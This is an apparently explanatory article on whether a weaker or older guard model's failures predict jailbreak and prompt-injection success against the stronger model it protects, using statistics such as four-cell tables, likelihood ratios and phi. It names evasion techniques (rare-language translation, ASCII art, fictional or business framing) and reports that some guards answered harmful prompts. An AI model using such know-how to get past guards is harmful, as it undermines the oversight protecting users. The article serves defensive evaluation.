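# Whether a weaker or older guard model's vulnerabilities predict those of the stronger model it protects

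## Guard models and what it would mean for one to predict the model it protects

A guard model is an AI model that screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. The other model, usually larger and more capable, is called the protected model. Developers train chatbots and AI agents (models that act through software, for example by running commands or sending email) to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, and a guard provides a second chance to stop the harm. The guard is usually a language model too, with its own weaknesses. If a prompt gets past the guard, is the protected model likely to comply with it? And if the guard resists an attack, is that evidence that the protected model would too?

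Most dedicated guards follow a design that Meta's Llama Guard established in 2023. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), such a guard takes in a prompt, a list of hazard categories and, optionally, the response. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and names the categories at issue.

### What a guard reads

An input guard reads the prompt before the protected model does. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a version in which a small guard writes a short assessment of the query, and an ordinary pattern-matching program turns that text into a label of safe, unsafe or controversial. This takes little compute, but an input guard has no access to the protected model's answer.

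An output guard reads the protected model's answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built one that scores each token (a word or a piece of one) while the model is still writing. They found that a guard trained on conventional data had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. It got only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses right, and they had to train it further on 106,043 responses built around its failures. An output guard's verdict may therefore depend on something other than the answer it reads.

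Guard models can also check an agent's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes Auto-review, a guard in the coding agent Codex. Before Codex can run certain commands outside its sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer), a second model checks them. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and sends the agent an instruction not to try anything substantially similar.

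### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

Guards also differ in how they are built. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and sorted them into two classes. The first is specialised guards, which developers fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) only to spot harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is typical. Its developers trained Qwen3.5, a general-purpose open model, to produce a short label instead of a conversational reply. The second class is general models, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, that are prompted to judge whether a text is harmful, without further training.

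The difference could matter a good deal for prediction, because fine-tuning changes a model for one narrow task, while a prompted judge may be much like the model it protects. Waibl and colleagues found a small sign that kinship between models can affect a guard's results. In their first run, a Mistral model scored about 97% as a guard, suspiciously far ahead of the rest, but an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic test prompts. After they paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

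The main reason to use a smaller model is that a guard has to run on all the traffic, so its cost and delay fall on every user, including the great majority who ask for nothing harmful. Most current dedicated guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *BELLS-O*, the specialised guards were about five times faster than the general models on ordinary harmful content, with no significant difference in detection between the best of each type. The guard that Lenin and colleagues released has only 0.8 billion parameters and adds 0.37 milliseconds per token when it screens 64 answers at once on a single high-end chip.

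The case for an older model has more to do with trust. A model that has been in service for months has a record, and a new one doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a version of this point: the company rated its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment as somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. Its main offline monitor at the time was an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had itself replaced Opus 4.6. (An offline monitor reviews activity afterwards and so isn't strictly a guard, but the same considerations apply to choosing one.)

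### Two deployments in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a two-tier screen for biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse. Fast classifiers scan the messages in every conversation and determine only whether they concern one of those subjects. Some are updated versions of classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier models. If any classifier flags a conversation, a slower model trained to reason about safety matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A separate monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before this monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent.

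In biology, OpenAI also trains the protected model's refusals separately from its classifiers. It says it does this to "decorrelate our safeguards", meaning that a failure in one should not predict a failure in the other.

Anthropic's arrangement is broadly similar. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards. For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic using the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate trained language model, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, then handles the flagged request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November successors also share one underlying model, and Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology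 safeguards.

Whether a weaker model predicts a stronger one is mainly a question about the separate models in these systems. It fits the probe less well. The probe's only input is the protected model's internal state, so it has no independent reading of the conversation, and OpenAI trains its equivalents of the probe anew for each model.

### Attacks and error rates

The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in a prompt injection.

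Attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants, as scored by a stated judge. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled on a set of 1,810 prompt injections. OpenAI reports the result as 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Astra's rate for a single attempt could be as low as 0.6%, if every scenario were equally hard and the attempts independent, or as high as 8.5%, if attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest. The rate also depends on which safeguards are running. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without its production classifiers, and comparing a guard with the model it protects requires figures measured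 that way.

Guards are measured by two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags; the rest are its misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Both are needed, because a guard that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. In *BELLS-O*, the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. Those harmless prompts were written in the style of a jailbreak, so it would presumably do better on ordinary ones. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 wrongly flagged requests in every million harmless ones.

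Developers adjust their guards to reduce false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5's safeguards by about 85% for this reason. A guard's miss rate therefore depends partly on how strict its developer makes it. A more lenient setting will usually raise the miss rate, even if the protected model stays the same.

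### "Weaker" and "older"

A guard nearly always has fewer parameters than the model it protects, but it isn't necessarily less able in general or easier to fool. Size, general ability and resistance to attack are separate properties, though they often go together.

A guard's size is a poor predictor even of how well it does its own job. In the *GLiGuard* (2026) comparison, the largest guard, ShieldGemma-27B, classified harmful text substantially worse than several smaller ones. General ability isn't a reliable predictor either. Waibl and colleagues found that within a model family, the newer or larger models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks.

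Something similar holds for protected models. Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests. Yet without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of a conversation), it gave harmless responses to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, against 96.94% for Fable 5. The gap disappeared with the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service. Plain requests are not jailbreaks, but Anthropic also noted that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Yet it was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. A model can therefore become more resistant to one kind of attack while becoming less resistant to another.

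Calling a model older means only that its developer trained or released it earlier, not that it is smaller, less capable or easier to attack. Opus 4.8 is older than Fable 5.1 but is still a large general-purpose model, while the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard 2.0 came out in November 2026, after many of the models it might protect. Newer models do often resist attacks better. GPT-6 Astra refused far more reliably than its predecessors on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI points out that the earlier models were bound to do badly on this set, because the jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed to break past GPT models. But Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several turns and that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the improvement seems real, though its size is hard to estimate from the fixed set alone.

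### Four questions in one

"Does the guard predict the protected model?" could mean any of the following:

- Does the guard's overall failure rate predict the protected model's overall failure rate?
- Does failure on a particular input predict failure on that same input?
- Is the kind of attack that works best on one also the kind that works best on the other?
- Does prediction run equally well in both directions, from guard to protected model and back?

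An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A publisher runs an assistant that chats with readers about detective novels and must never reveal the murderer. A small guard model reads each question and is supposed to block any meant to get the assistant to reveal the ending. Testers write 100 such questions, 25 in each of four styles, and try them all on the guard and, separately, on the assistant with the guard switched off. The guard fails if it lets a question through, and the assistant fails if it names the murderer.

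| Style of question | Asked | Guard fails | Assistant fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhyming verse | 25 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Welsh | 25 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossword clue | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

On overall rates the guard does badly as a predictor. It fails on 40% of the questions and the assistant on 10%, so anyone who took the guard's figure as an estimate of the assistant's would be out by a factor of four. (It might still be useful if it were *reliably* four times too high, but finding that out would take many pairs of guards and protected models.)

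The guard is a much better predictor at the level of individual questions. The assistant fails on a quarter of the questions that the guard fails on, and on none of the others. But the guard doesn't predict which attack works best on the assistant. The guard is most vulnerable to Welsh, which the assistant handles perfectly, and the assistant is vulnerable to crossword clues, which work less well on the guard than Welsh or verse.

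Every question that defeats the assistant also defeats the guard, but only 10 of the 40 questions that defeat the guard also defeat the assistant. This pattern, in which everything that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one, is called nested weaknesses. When weaknesses are nested, the guard's success on a question is much better evidence about the protected model than its failure is.

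Now suppose that the publisher replaces the guard with one that fails on just ten questions, all of them in Welsh. The new guard and the assistant never fail on the same question, but both have a failure rate of 10%, so the guard would look like a perfect predictor on a chart of overall rates. It would stop all ten of the questions that make the assistant name the murderer. The old guard would have stopped none of them, so the new one is a much better guard.

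## How to measure whether one model's failures predict another's

To find out whether a guard and the model it protects fail on the same inputs, testers need to run the same attacks on both and record both results for each attack.

### The four-cell table

Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on both a guard and the model it protects. The guard misses 200 and the protected model obeys 100. Of the 1,000 attacks, 60 succeed against both, 140 against only the guard, 40 against only the protected model, and 760 against neither.

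| | Model obeys | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard misses | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Guard catches | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model obeys 30% of the attacks that the guard misses (60 of 200) and would obey 5% of those that the guard catches (40 of 800). A defender who discovers that an attack got past the guard can therefore estimate a 30% chance that the model obeyed it. The 5% is the share of the guard's blocks that prevented harm, since the model would have refused the other 760 attacks anyway.

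Testers have to turn off the guard's blocking to fill in the row for attacks it catches. In normal service, the protected model never answers a blocked attack, so nobody learns how it would have responded. Studies of medical tests have a similar problem when the result of one test determines who gets the next. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, accuracy estimates from such studies are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for this selection.

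Testers also have to record the guard's verdict separately from the model's answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around one model and scored each by whether the final answer was harmful. Two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their results correlated perfectly only because every answer was the model's own.

### Likelihood ratios

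Both the 30% and the 5% depend on how often the model obeys attacks in general. A likelihood ratio isolates how much the guard's verdict changes the odds that the model obeys. The guard misses 60% of the attacks that the model obeys (60 of 100) but only 15.6% of those that it refuses (140 of 900). The likelihood ratio of a miss is therefore 60% divided by 15.6%, or about 3.9. For a catch, the ratio is 40% divided by 84.4%, or 0.47.

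The likelihood ratio for a guard's verdict is the number by which the verdict multiplies the odds that the model will obey an attack. Before the verdict, those odds are 1 to 9. A miss changes them to 3 to 7 (the 30% in the table), and a catch changes them to 1 to 19 (the 5%), so a miss roughly quadruples the odds of a harmful answer and a catch roughly halves them. A ratio of 1 would mean that the verdict was no evidence either way. If weaknesses were nested, so that the guard missed every attack the model obeyed, the ratio for a catch would be zero.

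The ratios can be reused when the attacks change. If the model obeyed only 1% of a new set, a miss by the guard would raise the chance that the model obeys that attack to about 3.75%, well below 30%. This assumes that the ratios stay the same on the new attacks, which isn't guaranteed.

### Phi

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no results. Multiply the two cells in which both models fail or both hold, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

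phi = (60 × 760 − 140 × 40) / √(200 × 800 × 100 × 900) = 0.33

If the failures were unrelated, phi would be zero. The guard misses 20% of all attacks, so by chance it would miss 20 of the 100 that the model obeys. It actually misses 60. Phi is therefore a measure of error correlation: how much more often two models fail on the same inputs than their separate failure rates would produce by chance. (Raw agreement is a poor substitute. The two models have the same result on 82% of the attacks, but chance alone would give 74%.)

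Phi can reach 1 only if both models fail equally often. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives its maximum as √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))), where p is the lower failure rate and q the higher. Phi reaches this maximum when every input that defeats the model with the lower failure rate also defeats the other. In the example, the maximum is 0.67, so a phi of 0.33 is half of it.

A defender can use phi to compare many pairs of guards and models, preferably alongside the ceiling for each pair. Phi is less useful for deciding what to do about one missed attack, because it combines the evidence from misses and catches in a single number. It is also the same in both directions, while the conditional rates differ. The model obeys 30% of the attacks the guard misses, and the guard misses 60% of the attacks the model obeys.

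### Why two attack success rates are not enough

If the testers had published only the overall failure rates, 20% for the guard and 10% for the model, readers would know only that somewhere between 0 and 100 attacks defeated both.

| Attacks that defeat both | Model obeys, if guard misses | Model obeys, if guard catches | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.5% | −0.17 |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 60 | 30% | 5% | 0.33 |
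| 100 | 50% | 0% | 0.67 |

The same two published rates are therefore consistent with three different cases. When the guard misses an attack, the protected model may be less likely to fail on it. The guard's verdict may not help predict whether the protected model fails. Or the protected model may resist every attack the guard catches.

Real systems differ this much too, and the difference can't be worked out from their separate miss rates. Yang tested several guards on 560 agent actions they should have blocked. Pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model prompted to act as a guard missed 10.5%. Seven actions got past both, about as many as expected by chance. Yang also paired the language model guard with another from the same developer that had the same miss rate. Twenty-nine actions got past both, compared with about six expected by chance.

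### Easy and hard attacks

A high phi doesn't have to mean that two models share a flaw. Some attacks are simply better than others, and a good attack tends to work on everything. The worked example could have come about entirely in this way:

| | Attacks | Guard misses | Model obeys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Weak attacks | 800 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 60 |

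The guard misses 60% of the strong attacks, and the model obeys 50% of them. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 30% of the strong attacks, or 60 attacks, which matches the table. The model refuses all the weak attacks. Within each group, the guard's verdict doesn't help predict whether the model will obey, yet phi is 0.33 over the whole set.

The guard's misses still help predict the model's failures for a defender who doesn't know which attacks are strong, because most of the attacks that the guard misses are strong. But a defender who already knows that an attack is strong learns nothing more from a miss, since the model obeys half of the strong attacks whether or not the guard catches them. The correlation would also disappear if attackers stopped using weak attacks.

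A harmful request that the model answers without a jailbreak is an extreme case of an easy attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore pairs each attack success rate with a baseline, the share of responses that are unsafe when the same requests are sent without an attack.

Differences in difficulty between requests can explain much of the association between two safeguards' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the unprotected model answered each of 100 harmful requests, and the average phi between pairs of safeguards fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. These averages exclude pairs that included a guard model, because it blocked nearly everything. On a second model that refused far more often, difficulty explained only 34% of the association.

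There is no neutral way to correct for question difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models seemed strongly correlated until the analysis allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the correlation then disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the paper had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When it used only OpenAI's models to do this, those models no longer looked correlated with each other, and the correlation returned as other developers' models were added. If every model in a study fails on the same question because of a shared flaw, the correction treats the question as hard and removes the correlation that the study was trying to detect.

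Yang ran into the same problem with guards. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess shared failures, depending on which other guards were used to measure difficulty and on what counted as a miss. It seems best to report phi both before and after correcting for difficulty, and to treat neither as the true figure.

Some sets of prompts allow a finer correction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. For every model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was, then subtracted both. This left the model's reaction to particular combinations, which general difficulty cannot explain.

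### Deciding whether the model obeyed

An automated judge usually decides which column of the table each answer belongs in, and such judges can disagree widely.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. The paper scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, followed the published StrongREJECT instructions, which score a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is.

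One type of jailbreak translated the request into less widely used languages. Across 150 cases (50 requests for each of three models), the attack succeeded 144 times (96.0%) according to keyword matching, 94 times (62.7%) according to the classifier and four times (2.7%) according to Qwen3-30B. It had the highest success rate of the eight attacks by keyword matching and the lowest by Qwen3-30B. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

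Qwen3-30B wasn't always the strictest judge, though. It counted 56 successes for a jailbreak based on fictional scenarios, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to settle such disagreements and did not repeat the full experiment, so the study is good evidence that the choice of judge matters but weaker evidence about which judge is right.

A bad judge could create a false correlation. For example, a small guard may well miss requests in languages it handles poorly. If a keyword judge then treats the protected model's translations of those requests as compliance, the attacks count as failures of both models, although the protected model gave no help.

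Judges whose mistakes are unrelated to the guard's verdict make phi too low instead. If a judge recognises 90% of cases where the model obeys and wrongly counts 10% of refusals as obedience, the measured attack success rate in the worked example would be 18% instead of 10%. Phi would fall from 0.33 to 0.21, and the likelihood ratio of a miss from 3.9 to 2.3.

That judge's inaccuracy is realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The best, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of 400 responses and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. On a harder set of 330 responses with no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but about a third of the responses it labeled successful were not. Chang and colleagues found an even larger error when they audited their own judge,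 which often overlooked refusals. The audit lowered the measured average rate at which their models complied with jailbreaks from 52.8% to 27.8%.

The judge's errors also vary from model to model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates can still be 60% for one and 46% for the other if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They recommend checking the judge separately on every model.

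The correlation between two guards' failures also depends on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's guards sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human for review. Counting these as catches gave it a miss rate of 1.4%, and the phi correlations between its misses and those of three other guards were between 0.15 and 0.25. Counting them as misses raised its miss rate to 9.8% and each of those correlations to at least 0.33.

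### Samples and noise

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt once and obey it the next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When the model responded to each request once, none of the three judges counted any successes. When it responded to each request 100 times, keyword matching counted at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3-30B for 50%.

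Part of that rise may come from the judges. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successful, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of 50 failed responses as successful about 39.5% of the time. But a small real chance of success also accumulates over repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

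In a four-cell table, taking more samples from a model moves attacks from "refuses" to "obeys" even though the model hasn't changed. A better measure is how often the model obeys each prompt. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses from every model to every prompt and correlated these rates between models.

Twenty responses still leave some noise, which lowers the correlation even between two identical models. Researchers usually correct for this with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's responses into two halves and use the agreement between the halves to estimate the reliability of the full set. They then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.60 would become 0.75. The formula corrects for random noise but not for a judge's consistent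 mistakes, and it gives erratic results when the data are poor. When Alotaibi and Ahmed applied a correction of this kind, eight of their 21 pairs of safeguards had correlations above 1, which is impossible.

They also measured how much agreement their method could detect. Their judge changed its label on 4.7% of repeated calls, and two sets of its verdicts on identical responses correlated at 0.926. Two independent runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards correlated at only 0.620. They could therefore expect a phi of at most about 0.6 between two safeguards attacked separately.

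Using fewer attacks also makes the estimate less precise, especially when failures are rare. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% is about 24% to 37%. With 100 attacks instead of 1,000, only six would defeat both models, and the interval would be about 15% to 52%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack worked on roughly 15 of 100 requests on the more resistant of their two models. Their three estimates of how well the attack reproduced its own results on that model were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171.

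### Attacks tuned on one of the models

Testers often collect attacks by trying them on a model and keeping the ones that work. If they keep only those of the 1,000 attacks that the guard misses, they have 200, of which the protected model obeys 60. They can report that 30% rate, but they have no caught attacks to compare it with, so they can't calculate a likelihood ratio or phi. If they instead keep only the attacks that the protected model obeys, they have 100, of which the guard misses 60. The guard's miss rate then appears to be 60%, although it is 20% over the full set.

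Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of selection in ordinary language tests. For each of 18 models, they removed the questions that were easy for that model. Scores on the remaining questions generally fell for all the models, but they fell further for models built on the same base as the filtering model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has the same selection problem.

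Tuning changes the set of attacks more than filtering does, because the attacker rewrites each prompt until it gets past the guard. The rewritten prompt may exploit a quirk that the protected model lacks, or lose whatever made that model obey. The 30% from a general set of attacks could therefore be much too high for attacks tuned on the guard.

The table has to record what each model does with identical text, because in a deployed system one prompt has to get past both. Tuning a separate prompt on each model doesn't test this. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it shows whether attackers can get the same harmful *requests* past both defences using different wording for each.

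Picking out a model's worst prompts after a test introduces some bias, since a few will rank among the worst by chance. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by using half of each model's responses to choose its worst tenth of prompts and the other half to measure its failure rate on them. Testers could tune one set of attacks on the guard and another on the protected model, run both sets on both models, and report each set's results separately. A set developed on neither model would be better still for estimating the full table.

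## Missing an attack and obeying one are different failures

A guard fails when it labels a harmful input harmless. The protected model fails when it does what the input asks. Labelling and complying are different tasks, so there has to be some reason to expect that a failure at one goes with a failure at the other. The natural argument has three premises:

1. Both models depend on recognising harmful intent.
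2. Recognition improves with general ability, so a stronger model recognises whatever a weaker one does.
3. A model that recognises harm refuses to help with it.

If all three were true, the protected model would refuse everything that a weaker guard catches. In other words, their weaknesses would be nested.

### Whether both models look for harm

A guard can catch an attack without recognising any harm in it. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested guards on BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. One product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the harmful jailbreaks and almost none of the undisguised harmful requests. (The paper's main table seems to have the column headings for these two results swapped, judging by its results for each category of harm.) Its developers built LLM Guard to spot jailbreaks, so this isn't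 very surprising, but it means the guard was reacting to the disguise and not to the request itself.

Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers are a good way to check whether a guard is reacting to the wrapper rather than to harmful content. In BELLS-O, the 2026 successor to BELLS, Waibl and colleagues found that the median dedicated jailbreak detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, while the median for general models prompted as judges was 14.2%. If a guard flags an attack because of its wrapper, that is poor evidence that the protected model will recognise the harm.

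The first premise fits prompt injection even less well. An instruction to forward an email may be harmless in itself; it is an injection because it came from a web page instead of the user. Two dedicated detectors in BELLS-O, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, caught 92.1% and 95.6% of injections, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general models only whether a text was harmful, so a model could have answered correctly and still missed the injection.

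That leaves harmful requests, plain or disguised, that a guard judges by their content. The other two premises matter mainly for those.

### Whether abler models catch more

BELLS, an early study, concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training for detecting harmful prompts. In January and February 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues asked six general models whether each prompt was harmful and compared their answers with the verdicts of five specialised products. Half of the BELLS score depends on avoiding false positives, a quarter on catching plain harmful requests and a quarter on catching jailbreaks. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and was itself GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

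The comparison was a little unfair to the specialised products. GPT-4 had helped label the prompts, some of the products were meant to detect only jailbreaks, and the ranking left out guards such as IBM's Granite Guardian, which did well in later tests.

BELLS-O is larger and has separate datasets for each task. For content moderation, Waibl and colleagues used 1,400 undisguised requests, 1,100 of them harmful, and 1,300 requests paired with answers. For jailbreaks, they used 19,049 prompts. They made 6,406 of these by applying 13 techniques to 720 requests, and another 9,069 with a tool that stacks techniques. The rest came from two public collections. For the injection test, they used 2,228 prompts from two other public collections.

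In content moderation, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it detected harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard from Alibaba, caught 94.9% of them, and the 0.6-billion version caught 92.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model, caught 74.0%. Some of that gap came from the very short instructions given to every general model, since longer ones raised Sonnet's accuracy by 10 points in a separate trial. Qwen3Guard's result also depends on its mode, and the larger version would have caught only 82.3% in the looser one.

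General models did better on jailbreaks. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four datasets, and they raised far fewer false alarms. But if ability were the reason, a newer or larger model should also catch more than its older or smaller relative, and mostly this didn't happen:

| Older or smaller → newer or larger | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Difference (points) |
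|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 25.6% → 14.4% | 51.0 → 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 90.5% → 86.4% | 15.9% → 12.5% | 74.6 → 73.9 |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 74.4% → 68.3% | 29.3% → 9.7% | 45.1 → 58.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b → 120b | 67.3% → 88.2% | about 9% → 14.7% | about 58 → 73.5 |

Waibl and colleagues compared six such pairs. The false-positive rate fell in five of them, and in three of those five the detection rate fell too. The exception is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, where the larger version caught many more attacks. That result is somewhat uncertain because the smaller version returned no usable verdict on more than a quarter of the prompts, and its rates exclude those prompts. All the jailbreak figures come from a single run.

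The last column of the table is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, a rough measure of how well a judge separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It rises clearly in three of the four pairs, so recognition seems to improve with ability. Outside the gpt-oss pair, though, the improvement came from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses.

For the second premise, the misses are what count. GPT-5.4's detection rate was 4.1 points below GPT-5.2's, so on average it must have missed at least that share of the attacks after its predecessor had caught them. For the larger Ministral the figure is at least 6.1%. Even within a family, then, a catch by the weaker judge doesn't guarantee a catch by the stronger one. (The premise also leaves out attacks that only the stronger model can understand.)

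The newer models may recognise these attacks but have a higher threshold for flagging them, and yes-or-no verdicts can't rule this out. Even that wouldn't support the prediction, because developers also try to stop their assistants from refusing harmless requests, and a model that has become less likely to flag attacks may also have become less likely to refuse them.

### Why a guard's benchmark score may not even describe the guard

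A guard's miss rate can change greatly from one set of attacks to another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts, about half of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

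These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, and the two sets mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything would therefore score worse on the new prompts even if it caught the same share of the harmful ones.

Young's other results make it possible to correct for this. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so it did get much worse at detecting harmful prompts. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B also fell, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. It was about equally bad at both, and the apparent drop came from the mixture of prompts.

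Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training, but the test can't show this. The new prompts avoid openly harmful words, so they may simply be harder. It is also debatable whether a guard should block some of them. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database, and a guard with no other information might reasonably let that through. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result.

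Whatever the cause, a guard that misses 10% of one set of harmful prompts and about two thirds of another has no single miss rate that could be used to estimate the protected model's failure rate. A good score on a public benchmark may mostly reflect familiar wording, and attackers can use other wording.

Size didn't help in Young's test either. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma was more accurate than the 9-billion version (62.4% against 54.7%), and Llama Guard 3-1B was more accurate than Llama Guard 3-8B (59.9% against 48.4%). But the smaller Llama Guard classified only 64.1% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 97.3% for the larger one.

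Two of the ten guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of labeling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote a substantive reply in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of those replies contained the harmful material the prompt had asked for. Young guesses that the prompts triggered behavior left over from the general assistants on which developers had built these guards.

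### What the guard benchmarks do not test

BELLS-O and Young's test both measure how often guards catch or miss attacks, but neither checks whether the same prompts succeed on a protected model, so they supply only the row totals of the four-cell table. Waibl and colleagues chose not to check this because they think a guard should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not it works on a particular model. For the same reason, they left out attacks optimised against one target.

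That is a sensible way to compare guards, but it is much less useful for predicting which attacks will work on the protected model. In BELLS-O, the technique guards missed most often was ASCII art, in which the request is drawn as shapes made of typed characters. The median general model caught only 10.1% of these. The misses do no harm if the protected model can't read the drawings either, because it then has no request to obey. But the detection rate would be the same if the model could read them and the guard had let through a working attack.

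### Recognising harm and answering anyway

The simplest test of the third premise uses one model first to judge the prompt and then to answer it. This removes any difference in ability between the guard and the protected model. If recognizing harm led to refusal, the model would never answer a prompt it had judged harmful.

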